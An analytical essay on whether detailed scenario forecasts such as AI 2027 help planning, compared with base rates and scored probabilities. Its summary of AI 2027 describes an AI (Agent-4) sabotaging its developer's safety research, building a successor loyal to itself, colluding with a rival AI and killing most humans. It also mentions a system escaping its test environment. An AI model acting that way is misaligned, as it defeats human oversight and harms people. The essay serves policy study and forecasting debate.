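# Are detailed scenarios such as AI 2027 useful for planning, and how should they be weighed against base rates?

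## What AI 2027 is and how a scenario forecast differs from a probability

*AI 2027* (2025) describes, month by month, how AI could overtake people at every mental task by the end of 2027, and what might happen to the world afterwards. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work on governance at OpenAI. His co-authors are Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, the researchers Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, is a small nonprofit. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), US Vice President JD Vance read the scenario.

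Suppose another reader of AI 2027 is an official deciding whether to fund a programme to protect the leading American AI models from foreign theft. The work would take until the end of 2028. In the scenario, Chinese spies steal the best American model in February 2027. If she believes this will happen, she should fund something faster and cruder, because the programme would finish almost two years too late. If she treats the scenario as one guess among thousands, she can leave the schedule alone. Her decision depends partly on how likely the scenario is and partly on what kind of claim AI 2027 makes, which readers have often misunderstood.

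### The story

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, an invented company that stands in for whichever American firm leads the field. In 2025 its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, are unreliable. OpenBrain concentrates on models that help with AI research, and by early 2026 one of them, Agent-1, makes the company's progress on algorithms 50% faster. China, which is short of advanced chips, gathers its researchers around a single company, DeepCent.

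In the scenario, OpenBrain's Agent-2 arrives in January 2027 and triples the pace of algorithmic progress. China steals it the next month. By March, Agent-3 writes code better than the best human programmers, and in September Agent-4 surpasses every human AI researcher. Its 300,000 copies make a year's worth of algorithmic progress each week. But training has left Agent-4 with goals that OpenBrain never intended, and the company's safety team finds signs that it is sabotaging their research. A whistleblower leaks the team's memo. A committee of executives and government officials must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with the Chinese company DeepCent only two months behind.

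The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4, Agent-5 wins the US government's trust, and the American and Chinese AIs make a deal at humanity's expense. In mid-2030 their joint successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 against continuing. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, brings in outside researchers and builds models whose reasoning people can read. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best human at every mental task, still arrives in 2028, but it obeys a small and extremely powerful group of people.

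Lifland and his colleagues thought the race ending was the more likely of AI 2027's two endings, though they do not recommend either course. In episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI safety research, Lifland explained that they wrote the other ending by assuming that things went well and working backwards to what that would take. They also worried that a single ending would make them look more certain than they were.

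### How the authors made it

Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024, more than a year before publication. Kokotajlo and colleagues say in their foreword that they began at the present day, asked "what would happen next", wrote that period, and repeated the process until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started over, many times. They concede that much of the result is guesswork.

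Feedback and tabletop exercises constrained the guesswork in AI 2027. Over 100 people commented on drafts, including dozens of experts in AI governance or technical work. The authors also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis. AI Futures Project's *About Us* says that 8 to 14 people play for four hours, and that past players include congressional staffers and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Play begins in April 2027 of the story, just after the theft and the first superhuman coder, because the authors regard that as the last point where their predictions feel anywhere close to robust. Cyberattacks always occur, but the games otherwise vary. Sometimes China invades Taiwan, sometimes the AI does what people intended, and a few games have ended in a third world war.

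Players who started from the same position ended up in very different places, so the published endings are a selection from the many that Kokotajlo and colleagues had seen. They also warn that the pace of the later chapters is uncertain. They write that their forecast up to the end of 2026 mostly extends straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, AI in the scenario begins to speed up its own development, and they think progress from the level of a research engineer to better than any human could plausibly be about five times slower or faster than they depict.

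AI 2027 comes with separate research supplements on computing power, timelines, the speed of takeoff (how fast AI improves once it automates its own research), the goals AI systems might acquire, and security. The story draws on only some of this research. Lifland told AXRP that the computing figures went more or less straight into the story, and that the authors listed several hypotheses about AI goals and used the one they found most likely. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later and mainly explain the authors' reasoning. Moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 to fit a new estimate would have required a lot of rewriting.

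### What kind of claim it is

*AI 2027* is a scenario forecast, a detailed story of one possible future that its authors offer as a prediction, usually as the path they think most likely. Kokotajlo and colleagues write, "Our goal is predictive accuracy." In scenario planning, an older practice, people instead write several contrasting futures and test a plan against each, usually without naming the most likely one. A prescriptive scenario, by contrast, shows events going as its authors would like. One example is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 and which calls for delaying superintelligence to 2040. Introducing an interview with Kokotajlo on the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Rodriguez and Cox describe it as a proposal and not a prediction.

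The phrase "most likely path" can mislead, as Lifland explains in his AXRP interview. If each month carries a 3% chance of some startling event, the most likely outcome in any given month is that nothing startling happens, so an author who always writes down the most likely outcome will produce years of story without a surprise. Yet over 24 months, if the months are independent, the chance of at least one surprise is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. The history without surprises is more likely than any other particular history, but it is still a poor picture of what to expect.

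So AI 2027 has the looser aim of telling a story that is as plausible as possible at that level of detail, with a realistic amount of upheaval. Lifland suspects it should have included more. On large matters, such as whether the AI is misaligned and how involved the government gets, the scenario follows what its authors thought most likely. It also includes details they knew were improbable. For example, they had to give the AI specific goals, so they had it pursue things that help with almost any aim, such as knowledge and power, for their own sake. Lifland recalls giving that hypothesis perhaps a 10% or 20% chance.

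A probability forecast contains much less detail than a scenario. It is a number from 0 to 100% attached to a question worded precisely enough to score once the answer is known. Our official might ask for one on the question "Will a foreign government steal a leading American AI model before 1 January 2029?" A forecaster would often begin with a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in similar past cases. If spies had obtained the crucial secrets in 6 of 20 comparable projects (an invented figure), the base rate would be 30%, and the forecaster would adjust it up or down for whatever is special about AI. She would end up with a probability, but no account of how the thieves got in or what Washington did the next morning.

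Probabilities are easier to check than scenarios because a forecaster can produce hundreds of them. Someone who says "20% chance of rain" on a hundred days can check whether it rained on about twenty. *AI 2027* can't be checked this way because it is a single forecast about an event that happens at most once. Whether or not superhuman AI appears in 2027, the outcome alone won't prove whether it was right to call 2027 the most likely year. The scenario's smaller claims about earlier developments are easier to check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put progress on quantitative measures at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they raised to about 75% in July 2026.

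### The likeliest year and the middle year

AI 2027 added a note to its front page in November 2025 "to prevent misunderstandings". According to the note, 2027 was the modal year at the time of publication, and the medians were somewhat later. The mode is the most likely date, and the median is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of happening. The median is later than the mode when probability rises quickly to a peak and then falls slowly. Forecasts of AI tend to have this shape because the event might be close but might also take decades.

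Here is an invented forecast for the arrival of some AI milestone, made at the start of 2026:

| Year | Chance it arrives in that year | Chance it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 20% | 28% |
| 2028 | 15% | 43% |
| 2029 | 11% | 54% |
| 2030 | 9% | 63% |
| 2031–2035 | 22% in all | 85% |
| Later or never | 15% | |

The mode, or most likely single year, is 2027. It has a 20% chance, and there is a 72% chance that the milestone comes later or not at all. The median is 2029, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. The mode depends on dividing time into single years, since the five years from 2031 to 2035 together have a slightly higher probability than 2027.

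The official's security programme finishes at the end of 2028, so she needs the running total for that year rather than the mode or the median. On these numbers, there is a 43% chance that the AI she is worried about arrives before her defences are ready. She could reasonably reject 2027 as a prediction and still have good reason to hurry.

The authors' own forecasts were lopsided in the same way. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives their medians at publication for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that beats top human experts at practically every mental task. Kokotajlo's was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when the project began and moved to 2028 during the writing. The story kept its 2027 date because that was still the single year he thought most likely and also, as Alexander admits in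 *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", roughly one in which events move faster than in four out of five futures the authors would expect.

Few readers understood that. When the AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model, several newspapers compared the old mode with figures based on the new medians, which made the forecast seem to have changed more than it had. The AI Futures Project complained about the coverage but acknowledged that it had not reported its old medians very prominently. Lifland thinks the title was one reason so many people focused on the date.

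### What "useful" can mean

People who disagree about whether *AI 2027* is useful sometimes mean different things by "useful". Some may mean that it is accurate, so that events will go more or less as written. *AI 2027* aims to meet this standard, which is demanding for a story with so many details.

A scenario can expose gaps in a plan even if it never comes true. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare their work to the US military's war games over Taiwan. While writing AI 2027, they tried for a while to find a happy ending that would still hold if making AI safe took much longer than two or three months, but every version required geopolitics they found implausible. I would guess that a diplomat can learn more from that failure than from the date in the title. Similarly, the theft can help our official notice that her programme may protect very little until its final months, even if she doesn't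 expect a theft in February 2027.

One attraction of a scenario, Lifland told AXRP, is that it feels more pressing and real to readers than an abstract argument does. He puts the reaction to AI 2027 at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected. But a vivid story can persuade people just as well when it is wrong, so the size of its audience, which included the vice president, is not evidence that the forecast is right.

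The official's job is to make good decisions, but it is hardest to show that a scenario improved them, because one has to know what she would have done without it. Bare probabilities may not improve decisions either. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts. They argue that this is partly because someone who hears of a 20% chance learns little about whether her own choices would change it. They want forecasters to ask conditional questions instead, such as how likely the theft is if she funds the programme and how likely it is if she does not. *AI 2027* does branch on one decision, the committee's vote, but an official with a security budget does not make that decision.

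There are three views on what a planner should read. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think that writing out one future in full, as a best guess, reveals questions and connections that vaguer forecasts miss. Others prefer probabilities that are anchored in base rates and scored for accuracy, because each detail added to a story makes it less likely, even when it makes the story more convincing. Scenario planners recommend preparing for a range of contrasting futures rather than relying on one best guess, and Sarma and colleagues take a similar view.

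## The case for writing out one detailed future

The official with the security programme could describe it in one sentence: protect the leading American AI models from foreign theft by the end of 2028. Few people would object to that, but Kokotajlo and his colleagues consider this a bad sign, because a one-line plan leaves out the steps at which it might fail. They think that if she wrote down what happens in each quarter until the deadline, who does it and how everybody else responds, she would find steps she had never considered.

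*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, a 2025 essay from the AI Futures Project, defines scenario scrutiny as trying to write a plausible scenario in which a proposal makes the world better. It says that many proposals for handling AGI fail this test. The writer repeatedly asks what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing.

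### What a story exposes in a plan

Writing a detailed scenario can reveal that a proposal is nearly empty. Someone who calls for the democratic, multinational development of AGI has to say which countries take part and what they vote on, and may discover that they had nothing in mind beyond approval of democracy. It can also reveal that a proposal rests on a bad analogy. Government-funded retraining, for example, assumes that AI will lead to new jobs for the workers it displaces, as new machines usually have. In a story where AI does all office work, the writer must decide which jobs the retrained people take, and how long it takes automated researchers to solve robotics so that robots can fill those jobs too.

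The slogan "Beat China to AGI" leaves open what the winner would do with its lead. The AI Futures Project quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who asks this about a one-year lead. The winner could sabotage Chinese AI projects, license its technology to Beijing, or just enjoy fast growth until the rival systems arrive, and these choices lead to very different worlds.

The equilibrium question exposes plans that need somebody to act against their own interests. Suppose the official's programme requires strict security, which slows researchers down. A company with a rival two months behind it bears all of the delay, while much of the benefit goes to the country. So the company joins the programme and praises it, but is slow to carry it out. Unless the official has money or legal powers to change that, the programme will have little effect. A few lines of story are enough to reveal this problem,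 which is not visible in her one-sentence version.

One reader of the essay objected that governments often ignore their incentives, and gave Donald Trump's tariffs as an example. The AI Futures Project replied that equilibrium is only a sanity check, and that a plan that depends on a president behaving irrationally can still be reasonable if its author explains why he probably will. The answer is fair, but it weakens the test because the writer decides what counts as plausible behaviour.

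The most convincing example is a mistake the AI 2027 team caught while drafting their next scenario. They wanted the US and China to agree to a pause before either country had a superhuman coder. Then they noticed that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for verifying what the other side was doing, and that much of this technology did not exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story, "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", named after the American effort to develop Covid vaccines. This also changed what they thought governments should do now. Scott Alexander estimates in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the technology would take one to two years to get ready, so a government that waited for negotiations to begin would already be late.

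Writing the story helped these authors find the problem, but a diplomat who had worked on nuclear treaties could probably have pointed it out in a short conversation. They might also have found it with a checklist.

### The liability example

The essay's most developed example concerns liability laws, which would make AI developers pay for the harm their systems cause. In *AI 2027*, the committee must decide whether OpenBrain should carry on and risk losing control of Agent-4, or stop and lose its lead to DeepCent. The AI Futures Project sees no natural way to continue the story so that a liability law from 2026 resolves this dilemma. The law might have prevented some risky public releases earlier, but OpenBrain is using Agent-4 internally, and a company that expects victory or catastrophe within months has little reason to worry about a lawsuit.

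This weakens the case for liability less than it seems to, because the example begins after the dilemma has arisen. A law passed in 2026 would have most of its effect before then, by making boards and insurers more cautious about what the company builds. The AI Futures Project also accepts that someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI has a different scenario in mind, one in which the courts survive and the threat of damages is a deterrent. For laws that are only meant to help a little, the advice is to find a scenario in which the law matters, then ask how likely that scenario is and how much one had to change the default future to reach it.

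Scenario scrutiny may show that a liability law fails in AI 2027, but whether Congress should drop the idea depends on how likely that kind of future is, which can't be learned from the story. If the official gives a 30% chance to a race with misaligned AI and a 70% chance to a world where misuse is the main danger (invented figures), a law that is useless in the race may still be well worth passing.

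The AI Futures Project doesn't consider a good scenario sufficient either. It compares requiring a scenario to asking a construction firm for blueprints. A client can reasonably turn away a firm that has none, but good blueprints alone don't win the contract.

### A scenario that recommends

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), led by Larsen, is a detailed scenario of what would follow from Plan A, the policy its authors favour. They recommend only the policy itself and offer its effects as predictions. As Alexander puts it, America is wise "by narrative fiat", but other countries have to behave believably, which includes thwarting America when they have an incentive to.

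In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened. In 2029 the US and China agree to stop racing. New AI chips go only to data centres that both countries can inspect, companies publish their research on training new models, and firms in other countries catch up. By the mid-2030s AI systems are as good as top human experts. Governments hold them at about that level while the systems work on making AI safe, and superintelligence follows in 2040. Even with this slowdown, the economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary from 80,000 Hours.

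Working through the details produced constraints that a general call to slow down would lack. For example, the team estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. A government that cheats could hide the other 1.5% and train a secret military AI on them. Alexander reports that, by the team's calculation, the secret project would need somewhat more than a decade to give that government a decisive advantage. The deal therefore sets a deadline of about ten years for whatever the two countries want to do with the extra time.

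A breakdown would also be more dangerous the longer the deal had lasted, because factories would have kept making chips. In August 2026 Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that ten times more computing power might make AI research about three times faster. A hundred times more would then make it roughly ten times faster (3 × 3). His team therefore wants kill switches in the new data centres that either government can use. As a cruder backup, the US could build its data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the other side could easily seize them. The size of the danger is uncertain. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (Larsen, 2026) estimates that a tenfold cut in computing power would make the intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8.

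For the official, AI 2040 is closer than AI 2027 to the conditional forecasts that Sarma and colleagues asked for, because it describes what follows if a government makes a particular choice. But that choice is very demanding. According to figures the host read out on Lawfare, Kokotajlo thinks Plan A is 18% likely, up from 15% before an OpenAI system escaped its test environment in July 2026.

Alexander hopes that people will use Plan A as a "floor". When a politician proposes banning data centres or retraining workers, voters should ask whether the politician has any vision of where things end up, and whether it is as good as Plan A. This comparison is unfair because Plan A assumes an American government that makes only good decisions, while the politician's proposal has to get through the actual Congress. A fair comparison would assume the same government for both plans.

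### Making critics name the step

Larsen complains that rival plans for AI have not been worked out in nearly as much depth. They are deliberately abstract so that they fit many possible futures, which makes their trade-offs hard to examine and lets contradictions go unnoticed. Fitting many futures is also a virtue in a plan, but Larsen has a point that a plan is easier to criticize usefully when every step is written down.

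The early reaction to AI 2040, all of it in less than a month, supports him. Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, objected to the growing stock of chips, which he called "dry tinder" for an intelligence explosion if the deal collapsed. Larsen responded by suggesting a version of the plan that limits chips more and algorithms less. The AI researcher Richard Ngo thought AI 2040 was reinforcing a harmful story about a race with China. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Ngo might be right, and that he regretted writing a scenario with no important domestic regulation before the deal with China. He now thinks serious rules at home would make a deal more likely.

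A longer exchange followed AI 2027. Most critics had concentrated on the date, but Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, disputed a different assumption in *My response to AI 2027*. He expects superhuman AI later than 2027, but was willing to suppose that it comes quickly. In his reading, the race ending assumes that the leading AI becomes almost godlike while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays about the same. He pointed out that this is hard to reconcile with the scenario's own chart of technologies, in which people can expect cures for cancer and ageing by 2029.

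Buterin then challenged the extinction scene, in which biological weapons are secretly released. He guesses that better ventilation and filtering could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of four, instant warnings to infected people by three, and modest improvements to the immune system by one and a half. Together, these would cut it by a factor of 18. If each carrier of a disease would otherwise infect 15 people, each would then infect 15 ÷ 18, or about 0.8, and the disease would die out. The factors are rough, and multiplying them assumes that no measure makes another less effective. He also expects sensors that read the genetic sequences of new viruses to make a secret release much harder.

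Buterin admits that none of this gives humanity a clean victory. He argues that a high chance of even partial failure might deter an AI that already has a comfortable position in the world. He also assumes that the AI doesn't control every local security force, can't hack all defences at once, and doesn't talk people out of defending themselves.

Kokotajlo (2025) replies in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that nobody would be left to build these defences. He imagines that during 2028 the leading AIs and their companies buy up, join with or crush their competitors. The defences would then have to come from the same misaligned AIs that are planning the attack, and those AIs would sabotage them. He calls this his "headcanon", a fan's word for a belief about a story that isn't in the text. Even after many drafts and comments from over 100 people, AI 2027 did not spell out this step, on which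 human extinction in the scenario depends, and Kokotajlo explained it only in response to a hostile reader.

After this exchange the disagreement was much narrower. Kokotajlo conceded that real events would be messier than the scenario and that longer timelines leave more room for defence. He thinks a six-month lead would probably be too large for trustworthy AIs to overcome. Davidson, who joined the discussion, thinks six months might not matter much when physical infrastructure takes years to build. Much therefore depends on whether a company with a trustworthy AI is still close behind the leader.

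Policy depends on whether defence can keep up. Buterin still wants to slow down superintelligence, perhaps with a treaty on advanced hardware, and he supports research on making AI safe. But if defence can keep up, helping one well-meaning company get far ahead becomes dangerous, because it removes the rivals who could resist if that company's AI goes wrong. Opposing openly available models also becomes riskier. Kokotajlo agreed with him about open models and the danger of a single dominant AI, but they disagreed about how far to rely on making society harder to attack. Kokotajlo compared the problem to murder, which we prevent by catching murderers because giving everyone body armour isn't feasible. Our official faces a smaller version of the same choice. Buterin's view suggests that some of her money might do more good in virus detection than in guarding one company's models, while Kokotajlo's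 implies that the detectors would arrive too late and that the outcome depends on whether the leading AI can be trusted.

### Do critics owe a rival story?

Kokotajlo also asked Buterin to write a three-to-five-page scenario. One page would cover defences that people could start building now, another would describe where events diverge from AI 2027, and the rest would show why the misaligned AIs fail to take over by about 2035. He predicted that Buterin would run into problems. For instance, Buterin wants decision-makers to have AI assistants that protect them from manipulation, but perhaps nobody can build such assistants until 2028, when OpenBrain's AI might already be undermining anyone who tries to build them.

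Asking critics to write their own scenario is somewhat unfair. An engineer who shows that a beam will crack does not have to design another bridge. Someone may know a great deal about vaccines or chip factories but have no idea what the world will look like in 2035, and may say nothing if an objection has to come with a history of the next decade. A five-page scenario also adds many new details to dispute, most of which have nothing to do with the original objection.

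But Buterin was also proposing that society rely on defensive technology, and any proposal can have hidden gaps. It seems reasonable to require a critic who only denies a step to name it and give reasons, and a critic who recommends a different course to describe how it would work. Even then, one page on who builds the assistants, and when, would have been enough to test Kokotajlo's objection.

*AI 2027* announces on its front page plans to award thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. Some people have written their own without being challenged to. *Europe 2031* credits *AI 2027* as a major inspiration, and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, told Lawfare he was pleased to see the newer scenario, although he disagrees with parts of it.

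### What writers get and what readers get

In 2024 Lifland and others ran a workshop on scenario writing. They thought writing scenarios might help people clarify their views and notice considerations they had missed. According to *Scenario Forecasting Workshop*, each participant wrote a story in five stages, from the present to superintelligence. Participants then reviewed, discussed and revised the stories in groups of three.

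Participants asked each other conditional questions, such as when they would expect superintelligence if events followed a colleague's story up to stage two. They also asked whether humans would lose power and whether the future would be good. In a hypothetical case, a reader's median date for superintelligence is 2040. Seeing stage one happen wouldn't change that date, but seeing stage two happen would move it to 2030. The reader and the colleague then disagree mostly about whether stage two will happen, and they can stop arguing about the rest.

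Nearly all of the 23 people who filled in feedback forms called the workshop a good use of their time, and they generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion. Lifland thought the workshop was useful mostly as a "forcing function" that got people to do something they had wanted to do anyway. Dean and a colleague later ran a version for a student group, with about four hours of silent writing and small-group discussion. They dropped the questions about superintelligence and doom, which they considered an improvement. They also added forecasts of seven AI benchmarks, but in hindsight would have used about three.

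Satisfaction ratings don't measure whether anyone's forecasts became more accurate or anyone made a better plan. The participants had chosen to spend a day on scenarios, and people often enjoy exercises that raise their confidence without improving their judgment. The workshop also had no comparison group. A better test would randomly assign half the participants to write scenarios and the other half to spend the same amount of time listing arguments and estimating probabilities. Judges who didn't know who had used which method could then look for flaws in the plans, and the organisers could score the forecasts a year later.

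Still, the preference for writing fits the rest of the evidence. *AI 2027* credits "painting the whole picture" with raising questions its writers had missed, which is a benefit to the writers. They also discovered the verification problem while drafting and fixed it before publication. Readers of the finished scenario find a programme to develop verification technology in the right place and have no reason to suspect that it was once missing, because a smoother story reveals less about where the plan nearly failed.

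Readers may get some of the same benefit as the people who write a scenario. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio recommended AI 2027 partly because such scenarios can help people notice important questions. A group can also argue about one shared story more easily than about each member's own idea of the future. Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts Before They Arrive* (2026) gives this as a reason for using scenarios with unions and companies, who get something concrete to discuss instead of "an abstract debate about probabilities". Stories hold people's attention too, though a busy policymaker can take in a list of principles faster.

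Publishing a scenario also leaves a record. AI 2027 was meant to make it possible to judge years later who had been right, and it points to a scenario that Kokotajlo published in August 2021. It says the earlier scenario got many things wrong but foresaw sweeping controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million, though Kokotajlo's own team picked out those successes. A plain list of dated predictions would be just as easy to check, but a story also explains how one event leads to another, so readers who see an early prediction fail can reconsider the later ones.

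So the official shouldn't expect the main benefit to come from reading AI 2027 more carefully. She would probably learn more by spending an afternoon writing a one-page story of her own programme, which the AI Futures Project considers better than nothing, and then giving it to a colleague who wants it to fail.

Having a colleague test a detailed scenario helps a planner only if she accepts what the colleague finds. Kokotajlo told Lawfare about a war game that the Japanese navy held before the Battle of Midway in 1942. The officer playing the Americans placed his fleet to the north and wrecked the Japanese force. In Kokotajlo's telling, the planners dismissed the result because they assumed the Americans didn't know the Japanese were coming. The Americans did know, and Japan lost the battle.

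### The costs the authors admit

The AI Futures Project thinks the biggest risk of writing a scenario may be anchoring, or letting one story influence all later judgements too much. A best guess can still be unlikely, so the group advises choosing policies that would also work in many other plausible worlds, and says this is part of why it writes several scenarios. In a footnote, it mentions the simulation heuristic, the tendency to judge an event more likely when it is easier to imagine how it would happen.

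In the debate over Buterin's reply, for example, Lukas Finnveden doubted that humans would avert an AI takeover by offering the AIs a deal. He told Davidson that a short story in which they did so might help him feel that it was "more intuitively likely to happen". Such a story might have given him a reason he had missed, but it might also have changed his mind just by being a story, and it would be hard for him to tell which had happened.

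The essay also warns that someone who has filled in many details may wrongly feel that they understand the whole sequence, including the parts they glossed over. The AI Futures Project replies that scenarios still reduce confusion more than abstract arguments do, though it gives no evidence for this, and that outside reviewers can find the remaining gaps. The unwritten step in the race ending shows that reviewers can find such gaps, but also that a large one can remain after extensive review.

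Readers of a detailed scenario also can't tell which details are essential, meaning that a planner should act differently if they prove wrong, and which are there because the story needed something at that point. Kokotajlo now wishes he had taken a colleague's suggestion to use "AI 2028" as the title. Nor can readers tell how likely each event is meant to be. As the AI Futures Project observes, it is awkward to write "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI". AI 2027 gives some of this information in footnotes and supplements, but the story itself presents events its authors think very unlikely in the same way as events they expect.

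## The case for probabilities over stories

AI 2027 would be easier to use for planning if it gave a probability for each event. Forecasting researchers generally ask for probabilities instead of a story, because nobody can score a whole story and each added detail makes it less likely to come true.

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes this case against AI 2027. He likes the aim of getting people to act on AI risk, but he calls the plot a "house of improbable longshots". He thinks a serious analysis would have given a probability to each longshot, from making AI agents reliable to the political choices of 2027. He is kinder about the research supplement on timelines, whose opening chart shows when three forecasters (one of them a team) expected superhuman coders. By his reading, only one of the three gave at least a 50% chance of having them by 2027. Marcus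 rightly complains that this is missing from the story.

Marcus assumes that the scenario needs eight independent things to happen, each with a 5% chance, which he considers generous. The chance of all eight happening is 0.05⁸, or about one in 26 billion. He concludes that he is far more likely to be hit by an asteroid than to see the race ending come true.

This result comes almost entirely from the 5%, so it is less damaging than it sounds. If each step has a 50% chance, all eight happen 0.4% of the time, and at 85% they happen 27% of the time. The official with the security programme can't use the result until she knows where the numbers came from and whether the steps are independent.

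### Scoring a probability

Forecasters often use the Brier score to measure accuracy. For a yes-or-no question, it is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Nate Silver, who founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gave a series of estimates in 2015 and early 2016 of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. The forecasts in this table are the ones that Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016) quotes from him:

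| When | Silver's forecast | Score if Trump wins | Score if Trump loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | 2% | 0.960 | 0.0004 |
| September | 5% | 0.903 | 0.0025 |
| November | 6% | 0.884 | 0.0036 |
| Early December | 7% | 0.865 | 0.0049 |
| Early January | 12–13% (scored as 12.5%) | 0.766 | 0.0156 |

Trump won, so the middle column applies. The August score is (0.02 − 1)² = 0.960, close to the worst possible score of 1.

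A forecaster gets her best expected Brier score by announcing the probability she believes. If she believes the chance is q but announces p, she expects a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where lower is better. Only the first term depends on what she announces, and it is zero when p equals q. If she believes 30%, she expects to score 0.21 by saying so, and 0.25 if she says 10% to sound bold or 50% to sound cautious.

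One bad score doesn't prove that a forecast was foolish. Silver defended himself by pointing out that the nomination was only one event. If he had given fifty different candidates a 2% chance each, he should have expected one of them to win. With exactly one winner, his average score would have been about 0.02, which is excellent. Forecasting tournaments therefore ask many questions.

Nobody can score the full text of *AI 2027* in this way, as two bets on it illustrate. The *AI 2027* team bet a sceptic, Diego Basch, $100 that AI would reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028, which is a yes-or-no question with a single judge. They also bet the researcher Jan Kulveit that their scenario would prove as accurate as Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario. Judging a whole story's accuracy takes a panel, so they named a pool of possible judges that included the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock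 and the three best AI systems at the time of judgement.

Even so, the second bet produced something like a probability. Kulveit pays the team $800 if the new scenario is as accurate as the old one by April 2028, and receives $100 if it isn't, so the team breaks even if the new scenario has a one in nine chance of being as accurate. The team's announcement joked that these terms were "basically giving money away to Jan", which, taken literally, puts the chance below 11%.

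### What each detail costs

Imagine 1,000 equally likely futures. In 600 of them, an American company has AI that does most of its research by the end of 2028. In 300 of those, a foreign government steals the AI. In 150 of those, the theft lets that government catch up. All three happen in 150 of the 1,000 futures, or 15%.

Call the three events A, B and C. The calculation is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) · P(B|A) · P(C|A,B) = 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15,

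where the upright bar means "given that". Each new event can remove futures from the count but can never add any. This is the conjunction rule: a set of claims taken together can't be more probable than any one of them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), warned about "burdensome details". Extra details can only make a story less likely, but psychologists have found in experiments that they can make it more convincing. Yudkowsky wanted readers to ask how a futurist knows each detail of a story. If China breaks a treaty in the story, for example, a reader would ask why it is China, because an argument that somebody will break the treaty doesn't support the claim about China.

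An Alignment Forum entry on *burdensome details* adds that "all the details you make no claim about can be summed over". For example, the official wants to know whether any foreign government will steal a leading model before 2029. If she gives China a 22% chance of stealing one first, Russia 5% and everyone else 3%, her answer is 30%, and she doesn't need to specify the month or method. The theft in AI 2027, by China in February 2027, is only a small part of that 30%. She should plan for other possible thefts too, and should not relax because this one is unlikely.

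Each detail added to a scenario lowers the chance that all of it comes true. Fifty independent details, each 90% likely, have about a 0.5% chance of all being right (0.9⁵⁰). If the scenario also has eight main steps at 85% each, the chance that everything in it comes true is 27% of 0.5%, or roughly one in 700. Even an excellent forecaster who wrote such a scenario would almost certainly get something wrong.

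### Steps that stand or fall together

The figure of 27% for eight steps assumes independence, which is rarely true of a story about one technology. Suppose that the steps all depend on whether current methods of training AI keep working. In half of all worlds they do, and each step then has a 97% chance. In the other half they falter, and each step has a 73% chance. Someone who doesn't know which kind of world she is in should still give each step 85%, the average of the two. But the chance of all eight is now

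½ × 0.97⁸ + ½ × 0.73⁸ = ½ × 0.784 + ½ × 0.081 = 43%.

The chance rises because early successes are evidence about the later steps. Before any step has happened, the eighth looks 85% likely. After seven successes, she is probably in the world where training methods keep working, so the eighth step is 94% likely.

The 2016 American election is a real example of a shared cause. Quanta Magazine (2016) described a systematic polling error that underestimated Trump's support in key states by two to six percentage points. A candidate who needs three states and has a 30% chance in each wins all three 2.7% of the time (0.3³) if the polls err separately in each state, but 30% of the time if a single error decides all three. A reader commenting on Princeton Election Consortium's *Politics & Polls #20* thought the consortium's forecast was less robust than FiveThirtyEight's to errors shared between states.

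Dependence between steps can also make a scenario less likely. If a theft leads Washington to tighten security, the next theft becomes less likely. If we know only that each of eight steps is 85% likely, the chance that they all happen could be anything from 0% to 85%. The official would therefore learn more from finding out what the steps have in common than from arguing over whether one of them is 80% or 90% likely.

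Marcus also counts a late step as a failed one in his arithmetic. He says that a step that doesn't arrive on time moves the whole timeline back. But governments would still have wanted to prepare for a world in which everything in AI 2027 happens two years late, and his figure of one in 26 billion doesn't include that world.

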